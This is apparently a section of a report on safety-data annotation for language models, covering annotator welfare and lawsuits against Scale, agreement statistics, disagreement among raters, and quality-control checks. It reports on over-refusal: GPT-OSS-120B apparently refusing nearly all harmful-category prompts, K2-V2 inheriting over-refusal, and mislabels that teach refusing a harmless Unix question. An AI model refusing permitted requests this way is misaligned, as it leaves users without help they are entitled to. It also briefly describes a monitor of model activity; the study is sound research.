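According to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, the plaintiffs also claim "moral injury", the lasting harm that can come from acting against deeply held values. This is easier to connect with writing harmful prompts than with reading them, because an annotator has to imagine being someone planning an attack, while a content moderator reads what somebody else has written. Instructions to set aside one's own judgement could make the harm worse, although the allegations don't show whether they do.

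The most graphic accounts come from other kinds of data work. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told AFP about spending whole days outlining wounds in pictures of dead people, with no mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler that he annotated pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job writing messages for AI sex bots. He developed insomnia and PTSD. Both men now hold posts in the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay and conditions. Their experiences show how badly data work can affect people, but not how often writing safety prompts causes such harm.

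Scale's published response describes four kinds of protection:

- Workers receive notice in advance when a task may involve subjects such as violence or abuse.
- They can opt out of a project at any time without affecting their future work on the platform.
- They can attend weekly wellness sessions and use support programmes.
- They get detailed instructions about what a task requires.

Scale also told AFP that it provides an anonymous support hotline. One contributor quoted in Scale's statement says that workers can skip any task they are uncomfortable with, without having to explain why, and that he has never needed the wellness resources.

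Workers have answered that opting out meant leaving the project. Scale's statement doesn't really contradict this, since Scale promises that people can leave a project and still work on others. Permission to skip tasks helps when only a few are disturbing, but on a project that consists entirely of harmful prompts, someone who skips every disturbing task has in effect left. They must then wait for another project, and the union's survey suggests that this wait is often unpaid.

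Advance notice is useful only if it is accurate. A student who worked for Outlier told The Guardian that workers on one assignment had been promised no nudity or gore, but the student then received a pornographic soundtrack to transcribe. A source giving Scale's side told the newspaper that the company shuts down tasks when workers flag inappropriate content and doesn't take on projects involving pornography or child sexual abuse material. The student was doing transcription rather than producing safety data, but a safety project has the same problem if it warns workers about "violence" and the tasks turn out to involve children.

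### Lawsuits and complaints

Scale has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's case, without admitting liability. He filed it in San Francisco in December 2024, arguing that Scale had wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors, who don't get the minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks that California guarantees to employees. The employment law firm King & Siegel reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

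Under California law, a worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work. McKinney's complaint described pay cuts for slow work, transfers to worse-paid projects without notice, and software that took periodic screenshots.

Detailed manuals could also matter under this test. A company may specify what it wants from a contractor, but a manual that tells people to set aside their own judgement looks more like control over how they work. Because of the settlement, the court won't decide the question in this case.

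Other cases have produced less. The *Schuster* plaintiffs are suing for negligence and unfair business practices, and the court hadn't ruled on their claims when Workforce Bulletin described the case. The law firm that sued Scale in late 2024 has also brought the misclassification suit against Surge. On 9 May 2025, Chloe Agape, a former Scale worker in New York, filed another suit over wages. She had been a contractor, then an hourly employee and then a salaried one, and alleges that she did similar work in all three positions. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale the same day, according to Gazetteer SF.

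The newest dispute is about surveillance. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of an Outlier worker. Noyb alleges that Outlier let outside companies, including LinkedIn and Facebook, track workers while they did their jobs, made workers repeat biometric identity checks, and ignored their requests to see their own data. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that one tool, Fullstory, recorded cursor movements and keyboard input. On a safety project, those recordings could include the harmful prompts a worker typed, linked to their identity.

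Scale calls the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. It says it discloses its practices, obtains consent, and needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. EconoTimes also reports that on some projects Scale uses a separate tool, which workers choose to switch on, to record time and screen activity. No regulator has yet ruled on the complaints.

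## Label reliability and disagreement

Two annotators working from the same manual will still label some responses differently. How much this matters depends on how often they disagree and why.

### Agreement, reliability and correctness

Agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Reliability is how likely an item is to get the same label if someone labels it again. A correct label is the one the developer's policy requires, given the facts. A vendor can calculate agreement from any items that two people have labelled, but only someone who knows both the policy and the subject can check correctness.

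Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. Three annotators who have never used Unix might all mark the prompt "How do I kill all the children without killing the parent?" as violent. On Unix, a "child" is a program started by another program, so this is a routine question about stopping programs. The wrong label is also reliable, since three more people like them would probably choose it, and a model trained on it learns to refuse a system administrator. A programmer on the team would have labeled the prompt harmless, which would have lowered the agreement figure but improved the dataset.

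A panel's result can also be fairly stable when individual annotators often disagree. Suppose 60% of a large population would mark a certain response unsafe. Two people picked at random would agree about it only 52% of the time, and one person's label would be weak evidence of the population's view. But the percentage from a panel of 123 would usually fall within nine points of 60%.

### Correcting for chance

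Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 responses, and each marks 50 of them (5%) unsafe. They agree on 940.

| | Second annotator: unsafe | Second annotator: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: unsafe | 20 | 30 |
| First annotator: safe | 30 | 920 |

Agreement of 94% sounds excellent, but these annotators would agree on most responses even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would choose "unsafe" for $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of the responses and "safe" for $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$, so chance alone gives 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators fill. With observed agreement $p_o$ and expected agreement $p_e$,

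$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had marked half the responses unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

Both cases have 60 disagreements, but in the first case the second annotator accepted only 20 of the first annotator's 50 "unsafe" labels, while in the second they would have accepted 470 of 500. If a developer used the first annotator's labels to remove unsafe responses, the second annotator would dispute most of the removals in the first case and very few in the second.

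Kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger groups, missing labels and graded scales such as severity. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Real labels show the same effect. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election. Six language models labelled all of them, and 34 crowdworkers labelled a sample of 1,000, with three people per post. The table gives averages over pairs of annotators for four of the five labels.

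| Label | Agreement between people | Kappa | Agreement between models | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 91.34% | 0.32 | 94.75% | 0.62 |
| Satire | 92.06% | 0.16 | 94.22% | 0.53 |
| Conspiracy | 82.94% | 0.43 | 91.01% | 0.75 |
| Sensationalism | 68.33% | 0.23 | 82.83% | 0.60 |

People agreed most often about satire, but their kappa was lowest there because nearly all the agreement was about posts that plainly weren't satirical. The human kappas are rough because Wang and colleagues calculated them on batches of 25 posts. If hate speech was about as rare as in the models' labels (4% to 9% of posts), a typical batch had only one or two examples. Alpha for hate speech was lower still, at 0.18. The paper's introduction gives a much higher human alpha of 0.62, but that figure covers only the best set of annotations for each category.

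The models' labels were more consistent than the human labels, but not necessarily more accurate. On hate speech, kappa between the majority labels of the models and the crowdworkers averaged 0.43, compared with 0.62 between one model and another. The models' labels seem to reflect a shared standard for hate speech that differs somewhat from the crowdworkers'.

### Labelling BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

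Many safety projects reuse labels from two datasets made at Peking University. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, describe the first. They took provocative questions, mainly from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, write several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers with a college education then worked in two stages:

1. Check each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, and mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
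2. Rank the answers to the same question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

A harmful question paired with a safe answer counts as safe. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 question-answer pairs, an average of more than three per pair.

The crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels. Since 55.36% of the labels were "unsafe", they would have agreed on about 50.6% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. This is much higher than the kappa of 0.32 for hate speech in the election posts, even though the raw agreement is almost ten percentage points lower. Still, if exactly three people labelled every pair, their votes would have been split on about 27% of pairs at this level of agreement.

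Rankings were much less consistent. The crowdworkers agreed on which of two answers was more harmless only 60.91% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62.39% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, so a more varied team might have agreed less.

For the second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) employed 28 full-time annotators to label about 265,000 pairs, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Earlier annotators had been inconsistent even after extensive training, so this time GPT-4 first suggested a label and wrote an analysis, and the annotator saw both beside the response before deciding. GPT-4 also inspected a sample of each finished batch before the human inspectors did.

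The team then measured agreement on the inspected data between GPT-4 and people in different roles.

| Pair | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and crowdworkers | 82.3% |
| Crowdworkers and researchers | 83.8% |
| Crowdworkers and the quality control team | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 and researchers | 86.2% |
| Project manager and researchers | 88.2% |

About half the pairs in the dataset are unsafe, so these percentages correspond to kappas of roughly 0.64 to 0.76. The project manager and the researchers presumably knew the policy best, but still disagreed on about one item in eight.

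These figures don't establish Ji and colleagues' claim that joint labelling made the data significantly more consistent than BeaverTails. The BeaverTails figure measures agreement among crowdworkers, which the table for PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't report. The PKU-SafeRLHF responses also had 32% less garbled or unclear text, which probably made them easier to label. A fair test would have had the same annotators label one set of responses with GPT-4's suggestions and a similar set without them.

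Such a test would also need correct labels for comparison, because a visible suggestion can raise agreement by itself. If GPT-4 mislabels a response and two annotators accept its reasoning, they agree but are both wrong. The later version, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), emphasizes speed more, explaining that GPT-4's analysis reduces how much annotators have to read closely. That is a good reason to use it, but annotators who read less closely are also less likely to notice GPT-4's mistakes.

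### Slips, unclear policy and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. Better training helps with the first cause, and clearer policy wording helps with the second. If values differ, somebody has to decide whose view the model should follow.

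One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. It comes from DICES, a dataset built to study disagreement, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The dataset also includes the raters' gender, age, education and ethnicity, and a reference label from safety experts for each conversation. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response.

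In one conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature, then asks, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

A rater who marked the conversation unsafe might have done so for any of the three reasons:

- **A slip:** The rater judged the user's false claim instead of the chatbot's response.
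- **Unclear policy:** The rater didn't know whether changing the subject was an adequate response to a false claim.
- **Different values:** The rater thinks a chatbot has a duty to correct falsehoods, while others think it can politely leave people to their beliefs.

A project lead could first remind raters to judge only the response. Anyone who then changes their label had probably made a mistake. The lead could then add a rule that changing the subject is acceptable. More raters would switch to "safe" and their labels would agree, but some would only be following the rule and would still think the chatbot should have corrected the user.

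The division works well for slips, but the other two causes overlap. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between the raters' views, even if the original problem looked like bad wording. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a policy that asks for "a sense of brotherhood", which nobody can make more precise without deciding whose idea of brotherhood counts.

### Inferring an annotator's rules

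The obvious way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them, but written explanations take time and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels:

1. Have GPT-4o list the words and phrases in BeaverTails that bear on safety, then merge similar ones. This left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Record which concepts each text contains, about ten on average.
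3. For each annotator, fit a simple model that predicts the labels from the concepts.
4. Compare the fitted models to see which concepts matter to one annotator and not to another.

One version of the model gives each concept a weight. If $c_j$ is 1 when concept $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j w_j c_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability and $b$ sets the starting point. No weight can be negative, so a concept can only make a text look less safe. This prevents odd rules such as "safe if it mentions food". The other version produces a list of rules, for example "unsafe if it mentions a drug and where to buy it, or a weapon and how to assemble it".

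As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o play two annotators, one who considered weapons safe and one who considered drugs safe. The fitted models correctly showed which was which. The method was less precise on real labels, so the inferred rules only roughly describe how someone labels. It reproduced 71% to 91% of the labels on part of BeaverTails, depending on the annotator and the version. On WildGuardMix, another dataset, the lists of rules identified only 48% to 62% of the responses that the annotators had marked unsafe.

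Oesterling and colleagues also compared five language models as annotators on BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the responses. The researchers suggest that relabelling BeaverTails with new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. They expect that people would likely disagree more often than the models did, because earlier work found that language models disagree less than people. But BeaverTails' own crowdworkers disagreed on about 18% of safety labels across all categories, which is within the models' range. The models also worked without detailed guidelines, which may explain some of their conflicts.

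For people, the researchers fitted a list of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels. They added concepts for what each side was doing, such as "model: changing the subject". Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely.
- Some considered it unsafe to change the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
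- Some objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, since this could encourage the user to continue.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as unclear policy. In the published example of each, the experts had marked the response safe. A project lead who saw only the percentage of matching labels might have retrained all three groups. But the other two groups have a reasonable objection that the policy doesn't answer, so retraining them would only hide the gap in the policy.

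Using this method, the researchers also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters marked the conversation unsafe, while those with less education marked it safe. The dataset has only 350 conversations, so a rule like this may depend on very few examples. The researchers also say their results can't predict what an individual will think.

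### Looking for wrong labels

Some apparent label errors come from misreading what a label means. The "chosen" response in a preference pair isn't necessarily safe, as was also true of the comparisons collected for Llama 2. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to check pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

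| Dataset | "Chosen" responses judged unsafe | "Rejected" responses judged safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82.2% | 2.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 6.6% | 87.2% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen response was often the less harmful of two harmful ones, and in HH-RLHF, the rejected response was often safe but less helpful. The labels could still be right by their own definitions. When the researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, 11.8% of the original 92,840 pairs remained. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, reports a similar problem in *BeaverTails*, where 45% of the preferred responses were harmful.

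Sometimes an auditor disagrees with a label because the auditor is applying a different policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) rejudged PKU-SafeRLHF responses under rules based on those of MLCommons, and some labels changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Most of these were for borderline responses that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm. The original policy allowed more of these responses, so the paper attributes the changes to systematic differences between the two policies, not to random mistakes.

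In the largest of these audits, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) checked all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF for records that conflict with similar ones. For each pair, they found the 15 most similar prompts and measured how showing a language model one of those examples changed the probability it assigned to the response that people had chosen. A large drop meant the record might be wrong. They also flagged records at the other extreme, where the probability had been very low to begin with.

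This gave 8,500 suspicious records. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and found faults in 3,873 records altogether. In some of these, the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Gemini marked the flagged record as faulty in 32.4% of the comparisons, against 14.9% when the team picked records at random.

The 14.9% figure for HH-RLHF comes from one language model's decisions, without any new human labels, and the model saw each random record beside its most contradictory neighbour, so the figure should not be read as the share of the dataset that is mislabelled. Song and colleagues tested this more carefully on the dataset's test set, where Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, by giving the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three judges agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on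 48%. At least two judges confirmed 118 errors, but all three confirmed only 38. Agreement was harder to reach than on a yes-or-no label because the judges also had to say which record was wrong, but the exact number of errors clearly depends on the judge.

The training results give some further support. A model trained on the whole dataset preferred the recorded choice in 71% of clean records but only 41% of those that Gemini had found faulty. It had in effect learned the opposite of the faulty labels from the rest of the data. But correcting the labels only slightly raised the share of test pairs on which the model preferred the recorded choice, from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run for each version.

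Gemini confirmed faults at about the same rate in unusual prompts as in the whole dataset (1.8% of the prompts with the fewest close neighbours, compared with 1.7% overall). But the method detects errors by comparing similar prompts, so it may miss more errors in unusual ones.

A record whose label conflicts with those of its neighbours may also come from an annotator with unusual but defensible values. The method detects the conflict but can't distinguish this case from a labelling mistake.

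### Noise or information

Developers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which treats the minority's labels as mistakes. This is sensible when those labels are wrong, or when annotators have to follow a clear written policy.

DICES supports the view that disagreement between annotators contains information. Oesterling and colleagues compared each demographic group's majority label with the overall majority label, and found that most groups had labelled some conversations unsafe that the full panel had labelled safe. A model trained only on the overall majority labels would not learn that these groups objected.

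The proposed remedy is to add the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. But the method only has rules for marking text unsafe, so adding rules can only make the combined policy stricter. A group that found the majority too cautious would have no way to change the result, and the trained model would probably refuse more harmless requests.

Researchers also disagree about how much annotators' demographics matter. In the election study, annotators further to the political right were more likely to label posts as hate speech, but the correlation was only about 0.14. The result comes from about 3,000 judgements by 34 people, three of them Republicans, so a few people with unusual labelling habits could account for much of the correlation.

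Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested whether language models agree more with some demographic groups than others. They compared three models' labels with those of larger groups of people who had rated texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The models were at most about five percentage points more likely to agree with one group than another, and the favoured group varied by dataset. How much raters disagreed about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with an individual rater.

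Part of that result is unavoidable, since a model can't match both sides when raters disagree. The result also doesn't show that the disagreement was noise. Brown and colleagues point out that people may disagree about a text because it is difficult or because they have different views. Their finding suggests that recording a rater's gender, race and education won't explain most disputes, and that developers should look closely at the disputed texts.

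*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing datasets rely on too narrow a range of annotators. It notes that a question about drinking alcohol may be unremarkable in one culture and inappropriate in another. However, the paper's safety ratings came from language models given a description of a person's background, so they don't show how people with that background would judge a question.

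Even a developer who wants to preserve every view has to put something in the target response. Suppose 60% of annotators would refuse a request and 40% would answer it, and the developer includes both responses in those proportions. If $\pi$ is the model's probability of refusing, the loss for that choice is

$$L(\pi) = -0.6\ln\pi - 0.4\ln(1-\pi)$$

which is lowest at $\pi = 0.6$. The model would therefore learn to refuse about six times in ten. Users who sent the same request would get different treatment by chance, which neither group of annotators had wanted.

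The developer can use disagreement between raters when writing a single response. In the flat-Earth conversation, some raters wanted a correction and others were happy with a friendly change of subject. The target response could be: "The Earth is round, so there's no ice wall around the edge, but Antarctica does have ice cliffs tens of metres high. Would you like to hear how they form?" This corrects the claim in a friendly tone, so it might satisfy both groups.

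Some disputes have no such compromise. If one group thinks a chatbot should recommend a wine for dinner and another thinks it should never encourage drinking, the developer has to choose, perhaps with different rules for different countries. Keeping the individual labels alongside the chosen response is easy and lets the developer find the affected examples if the policy later changes.

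## Quality control

An error in a safety dataset can come from one tired annotator or from a mistake in the manual that all annotators follow, and the same check rarely catches both. The table lists eight checks in the order they are usually applied.

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualification test | People who misunderstand the task | People who pass and then rush, or use a chatbot |
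| Pilot batch | Unclear rules, and annotators who read them differently | Problems with rules that no pilot item touches |
| Hidden items with known answers | Random clicking, and care that slips over time | Mistakes on harder items, and errors in the answer key |
| Second review | Slips, and answers that break the manual | Mistakes in the manual itself |
| Repeated labelling | One annotator's mistakes and habits | Mistakes that most annotators make |
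| Expert adjudication | Wrong majority votes on disputed items | Wrong labels that nobody disputed |
| Automatic filters | Empty, broken and duplicated records | Errors that the program or judge can't recognise |
| Final audit sample | A high error rate across the dataset | Rare errors, and bad records outside the sample |

### Before the work starts

Crowdworkers who judged whether images matched their captions for *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) needed more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The researchers then screened them on five examples. Five examples are enough to exclude most people who have misunderstood the task, but too few to measure accuracy well, since someone who is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting all five right. A high approval rate doesn't guarantee honest work either. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for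 Your Prompts*, set the same 98% threshold for a survey and still suspected most participants on one platform of using a chatbot.

In a pilot batch, all the annotators label the same few items, and the project lead revises the manual where their answers differ. Three annotators who marked abusive passages for *Abusive Span Detection for Vietnamese Narrative Texts* (2023) raised their agreement score from 76.09% to 80.12% after a second round of training. The exercise used only 50 texts, so some of this gain may be chance.

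In a pilot, annotators seem to need examples of difficult cases. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) describes three researchers who labelled threats in driving scenes. Two of them didn't know the reasoning behind the labels, and at first their labels were noisier, especially on ambiguous scenes that called for a strict worst-case judgement. The paper concludes that annotators don't need the technical details but do need examples that show the project's safety preference.

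A pilot can test only the rules that its items involve. K2 has at least 120 harm categories, so a pilot of 50 prompts would leave at least 70 of them untested.

### While the work is under way

Hidden items look like ordinary tasks, but the vendor already knows the right label. If each annotator gets ten of them, half safe and half unsafe, and has to label at least eight correctly, someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time. An annotator who is right 80% of the time passes 68% of the time, so the test removes careless workers but keeps many mediocre ones. The items should be balanced because if nine of the ten were unsafe, an annotator could pass by marking everything unsafe.

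The answer key can also be wrong. If its writer mistook a question about killing "children" on Unix for a violent one, an annotator who knew that the word refers to processes would fail the item for labelling it correctly. Hidden items suit labelling much better than writing, because a request for a new prompt about fraud has no single right answer.

Writing tasks therefore depend more on a second review, in which another person reads the finished item. A reviewer can easily spot a harmless twin that is actually harmful, or a refusal that lectures the user when the manual forbids it. But reviewers follow the same manual, so they won't catch mistakes in it, such as Surge's ban on medical advice. They also see the first person's decision before making their own, which tempts them to agree. A vendor can measure this by planting errors in some items and counting how many the reviewers find.

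Repeated labelling avoids the temptation to go along with an existing label, because annotators don't see each other's labels. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) had three people independently label each of 2,264 actions by AI agents that operate computers, and used the majority label. Agreement was high (kappa 0.84). But a single experienced annotator had already removed steps that seemed uninformative, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen, and the other three could not correct any mistakes made at that stage.

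When annotators disagree, an expert can decide and add a rule to the manual to make similar cases easier. The expert's decision is still open to question, since the project manager and researchers for PKU-SafeRLHF disagreed on about one item in eight. A more serious problem is that the expert sees only disputed items, so if three annotators all wrongly mark the Unix question as violent, the expert never reviews it. A project can find some of these errors by also giving the expert a random sample of items on which all the annotators agreed.

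### Filters and the final audit

Programs can easily remove empty answers and near-duplicates. They are much less reliable at finding refusals, which they usually do by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Developers often want to remove refusals from ordinary training data, as the WildJailbreak researchers did.

Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, tested this on OpenOrca, a general fine-tuning dataset of 4.2 million examples. They used a language model, LongCat-2.0, to classify every example five times by whether the response delivered what the user had asked for. Examples where the response didn't do so counted as noncompliant. Noncompliance is broader than refusal, since it includes responses saying that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question.

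The most widely used list of refusal phrases matched only 6.3% of the examples that the model had marked noncompliant all five times. It also flagged about 23,600 examples that the model had marked compliant all five times, because phrases like "I cannot" also appear in normal answers. Researchers designed the list for the short, formulaic refusals that follow jailbreaks, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. But a developer who used it to clean general data would delete thousands of good answers and keep most of the bad ones.

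WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a response answers the request, found 94.1% of the noncompliant examples in a human-labelled set. But it flagged too many examples across the whole dataset, seven times as many as the five unanimous readings did.

The last check is to draw a random sample from the finished dataset and read it. If an auditor reads 100 records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Among the roughly 85,000 prompts K2's annotators produced, that would mean about 2,500 bad records.

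Glass and Miron checked 150 of the examples that LongCat-2.0 had marked compliant every time and found that four were noncompliant. That is only 2.7%, but this group contains about 4 million examples, so the model may have missed around 107,000 noncompliant ones, twice as many as the 54,000 it flagged as noncompliant every time. Because this estimate is based on just four errors, the real number could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 270,000. Glass and Miron sensibly describe their noncompliant examples as a subset and don't estimate how complete it is.

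An audit can also sample too few prompts of each type. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people read four prompts for each of the 84 types of harm in a test set, and 324 of the 336 passed. This is good evidence about the set as a whole, but four prompts can't show whether any one type is sound. The 12 failures could be scattered across many types or be every prompt sampled from three.

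### Llama 3's annotation tools

The safety fine-tuning data for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, came mainly from people working for vendors. Meta found this data prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the safety policy was nuanced, so it developed AI-assisted annotation tools to support its quality checks. It also wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals, used a classifier to check new answers against it, and had human editors and a model rewrite older answers.

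Meta reported, based on extensive ablations, that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity, but gave no figures for that comparison. It also didn't publish the vendors' error rate or explain what the annotation tools did. The tools may have suggested labels before people decided, as GPT-4 did for PKU-SafeRLHF, or flagged suspicious items afterwards. Flagging items afterwards is safer, because a suggestion can't influence an annotator who has already chosen a label.

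### Models as checkers

More recent projects explain how they use models to check data. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity while it writes and looks for signs of unsafe content. The monitor trains on labels rather than target responses, but a developer could check SFT data in the same way. For examples that already had labels from public datasets, the team used four steps:

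1. Convert the old label to the team's own taxonomy and have a judge model check it.
2. Keep the example if the two agree, and otherwise put it in a pool of hard cases.
3. Have several models label each hard case, more than once each.
4. Discard the example if they disagree about whether it is safe. If they disagree only about the type of harm, keep it only after a targeted review.

A model that had not helped write the generated examples labeled each one, and the team removed any example whose new label differed from the intended label.

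This should remove many wrong labels, but it also removes examples that are hard to judge, possibly including the question about car thieves' methods. The trained model most needs guidance on such requests. The team says it kept "high-confidence boundary cases", but doesn't report how many examples it discarded or what kind they were.

The rule was stricter for SingProbe's test set. Three models (Qwen3-235B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6) checked the label of each seed example, and the team kept only the examples whose labels all three accepted. The same models then wrote the new material for the test items, and Kimi-K2.6 alone marked the sentence at which each unsafe response became unsafe. If Kimi-K2.6 mislabels some kind of harmful advice as harmless, the error could affect the choice of seeds, the new text and the final labels. People verified a core set of 210 items, but the full version has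 2,428.

#### Choosing a classifier with human labels

For *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss language model, volunteers labelled a sample of the data, and the team used these labels to compare several classifiers. The best one, based on Qwen3-32B, then labelled the whole dataset (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*).

The labels identified ideologically controversial prompts, not harmful ones. Coles and colleagues place the labeling under supervised fine-tuning, but *Apertus* describes it as preparation for a later stage of preference training. In that stage, an ordinary reward model scored answers to uncontroversial prompts, while a judge with a charter of Swiss values assessed answers to controversial ones. A mislabeled prompt would therefore go to the wrong scorer.

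The classifier matched 73% of 800 human labels. The team chose it because it performed best of several options on those same labels, so its accuracy on new prompts may be slightly lower. Even at 73%, more than 100,000 prompts would have the wrong label. The volunteers also found the task difficult and were unanimous on only 52% of items, though on average 83% of them agreed with the majority.

So the human sample let the team measure how inaccurate the best classifier was, though it didn't produce an accurate one. Such a sample can also keep a team from choosing a much worse classifier. Glass and Miron gave their instructions to a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and compared both models with human labels on 450 examples. LongCat-2.0 agreed with the human labels on 83.3% of them in a single reading, and DeepSeek on 50.7%. DeepSeek usually accepted responses saying that the question couldn't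 be answered, which the human annotators counted as noncompliant, and it found only 8.7% of the noncompliant examples.

#### A rubric for every prompt

Li and colleagues, who work mainly at Tencent, tried to make judges more accurate by giving them more specific instructions. A model wrote a rubric for each prompt, based on a detailed policy for that type of harm. Each rubric lists the harms a response could cause, 4.5 on average, with exceptions to each. Here is an invented entry for the question about car thieves: "Unsafe if it explains how to defeat a particular lock or alarm. Exception: naming common methods without steps."

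The team compared the judges with human labels on 236 responses.

| Judge | General safety instructions | Policy for the type of harm | Rubric for the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy3 | 87.29% | 86.86% | 95.34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.17% | 84.75% | 90.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.51% | 82.63% | 89.41% |

Four trained safety classifiers agreed with people on between 69.07% and 87.29% of the same responses. With general instructions, the best judge got about one response in eight wrong, and the rubric reduced this to about one in 21. Giving judges the policy for the type of harm hardly helped, apparently because they needed a person or another model to work out what the policy meant for each prompt.

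Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, so it may have had an advantage in interpreting them. It was already the best judge with general instructions, but its lead over Qwen3.5-9B grew from two points to five with the rubrics.

The rubrics also increased agreement between the judges, raising pairwise kappa from 0.56–0.77 to 0.83–0.86. Some increase is bound to happen when judges read the same detailed text, and a mistake in that text would mislead all of them. Such mistakes seem rare, since experts approved 251 of 252 sampled rubrics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying policies, which a model drafted and experts revised, may still miss rare or local harms.

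Each rubric includes eight yes-or-no questions that score the response's usefulness from 0 to 3. This score helps catch needless refusals, which pass an ordinary safety check. GPT-OSS-120B rarely gave unsafe answers, but its average usefulness was below 1.5 for most types of harm, and Li and colleagues suspect that it tends to refuse everything. K2-V2 learned most of its answers from GPT-OSS-120B, so this finding makes it somewhat more likely that GPT-OSS-120B contributed to K2-V2's over-refusal. However, Li and colleagues' prompts were harmful, so the scores don't show how GPT-OSS-120B responds to harmless prompts that resemble them.

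### Judges with the same blind spots

Having several models check each item helps less than it seems to, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. On the main dataset, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%.

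The majority vote beat the best single model on only one of three datasets, by 0.2 points. The task was unrelated to safety, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the result is some reason for caution about rules like SingProbe's, which counts agreement among three models as verification.

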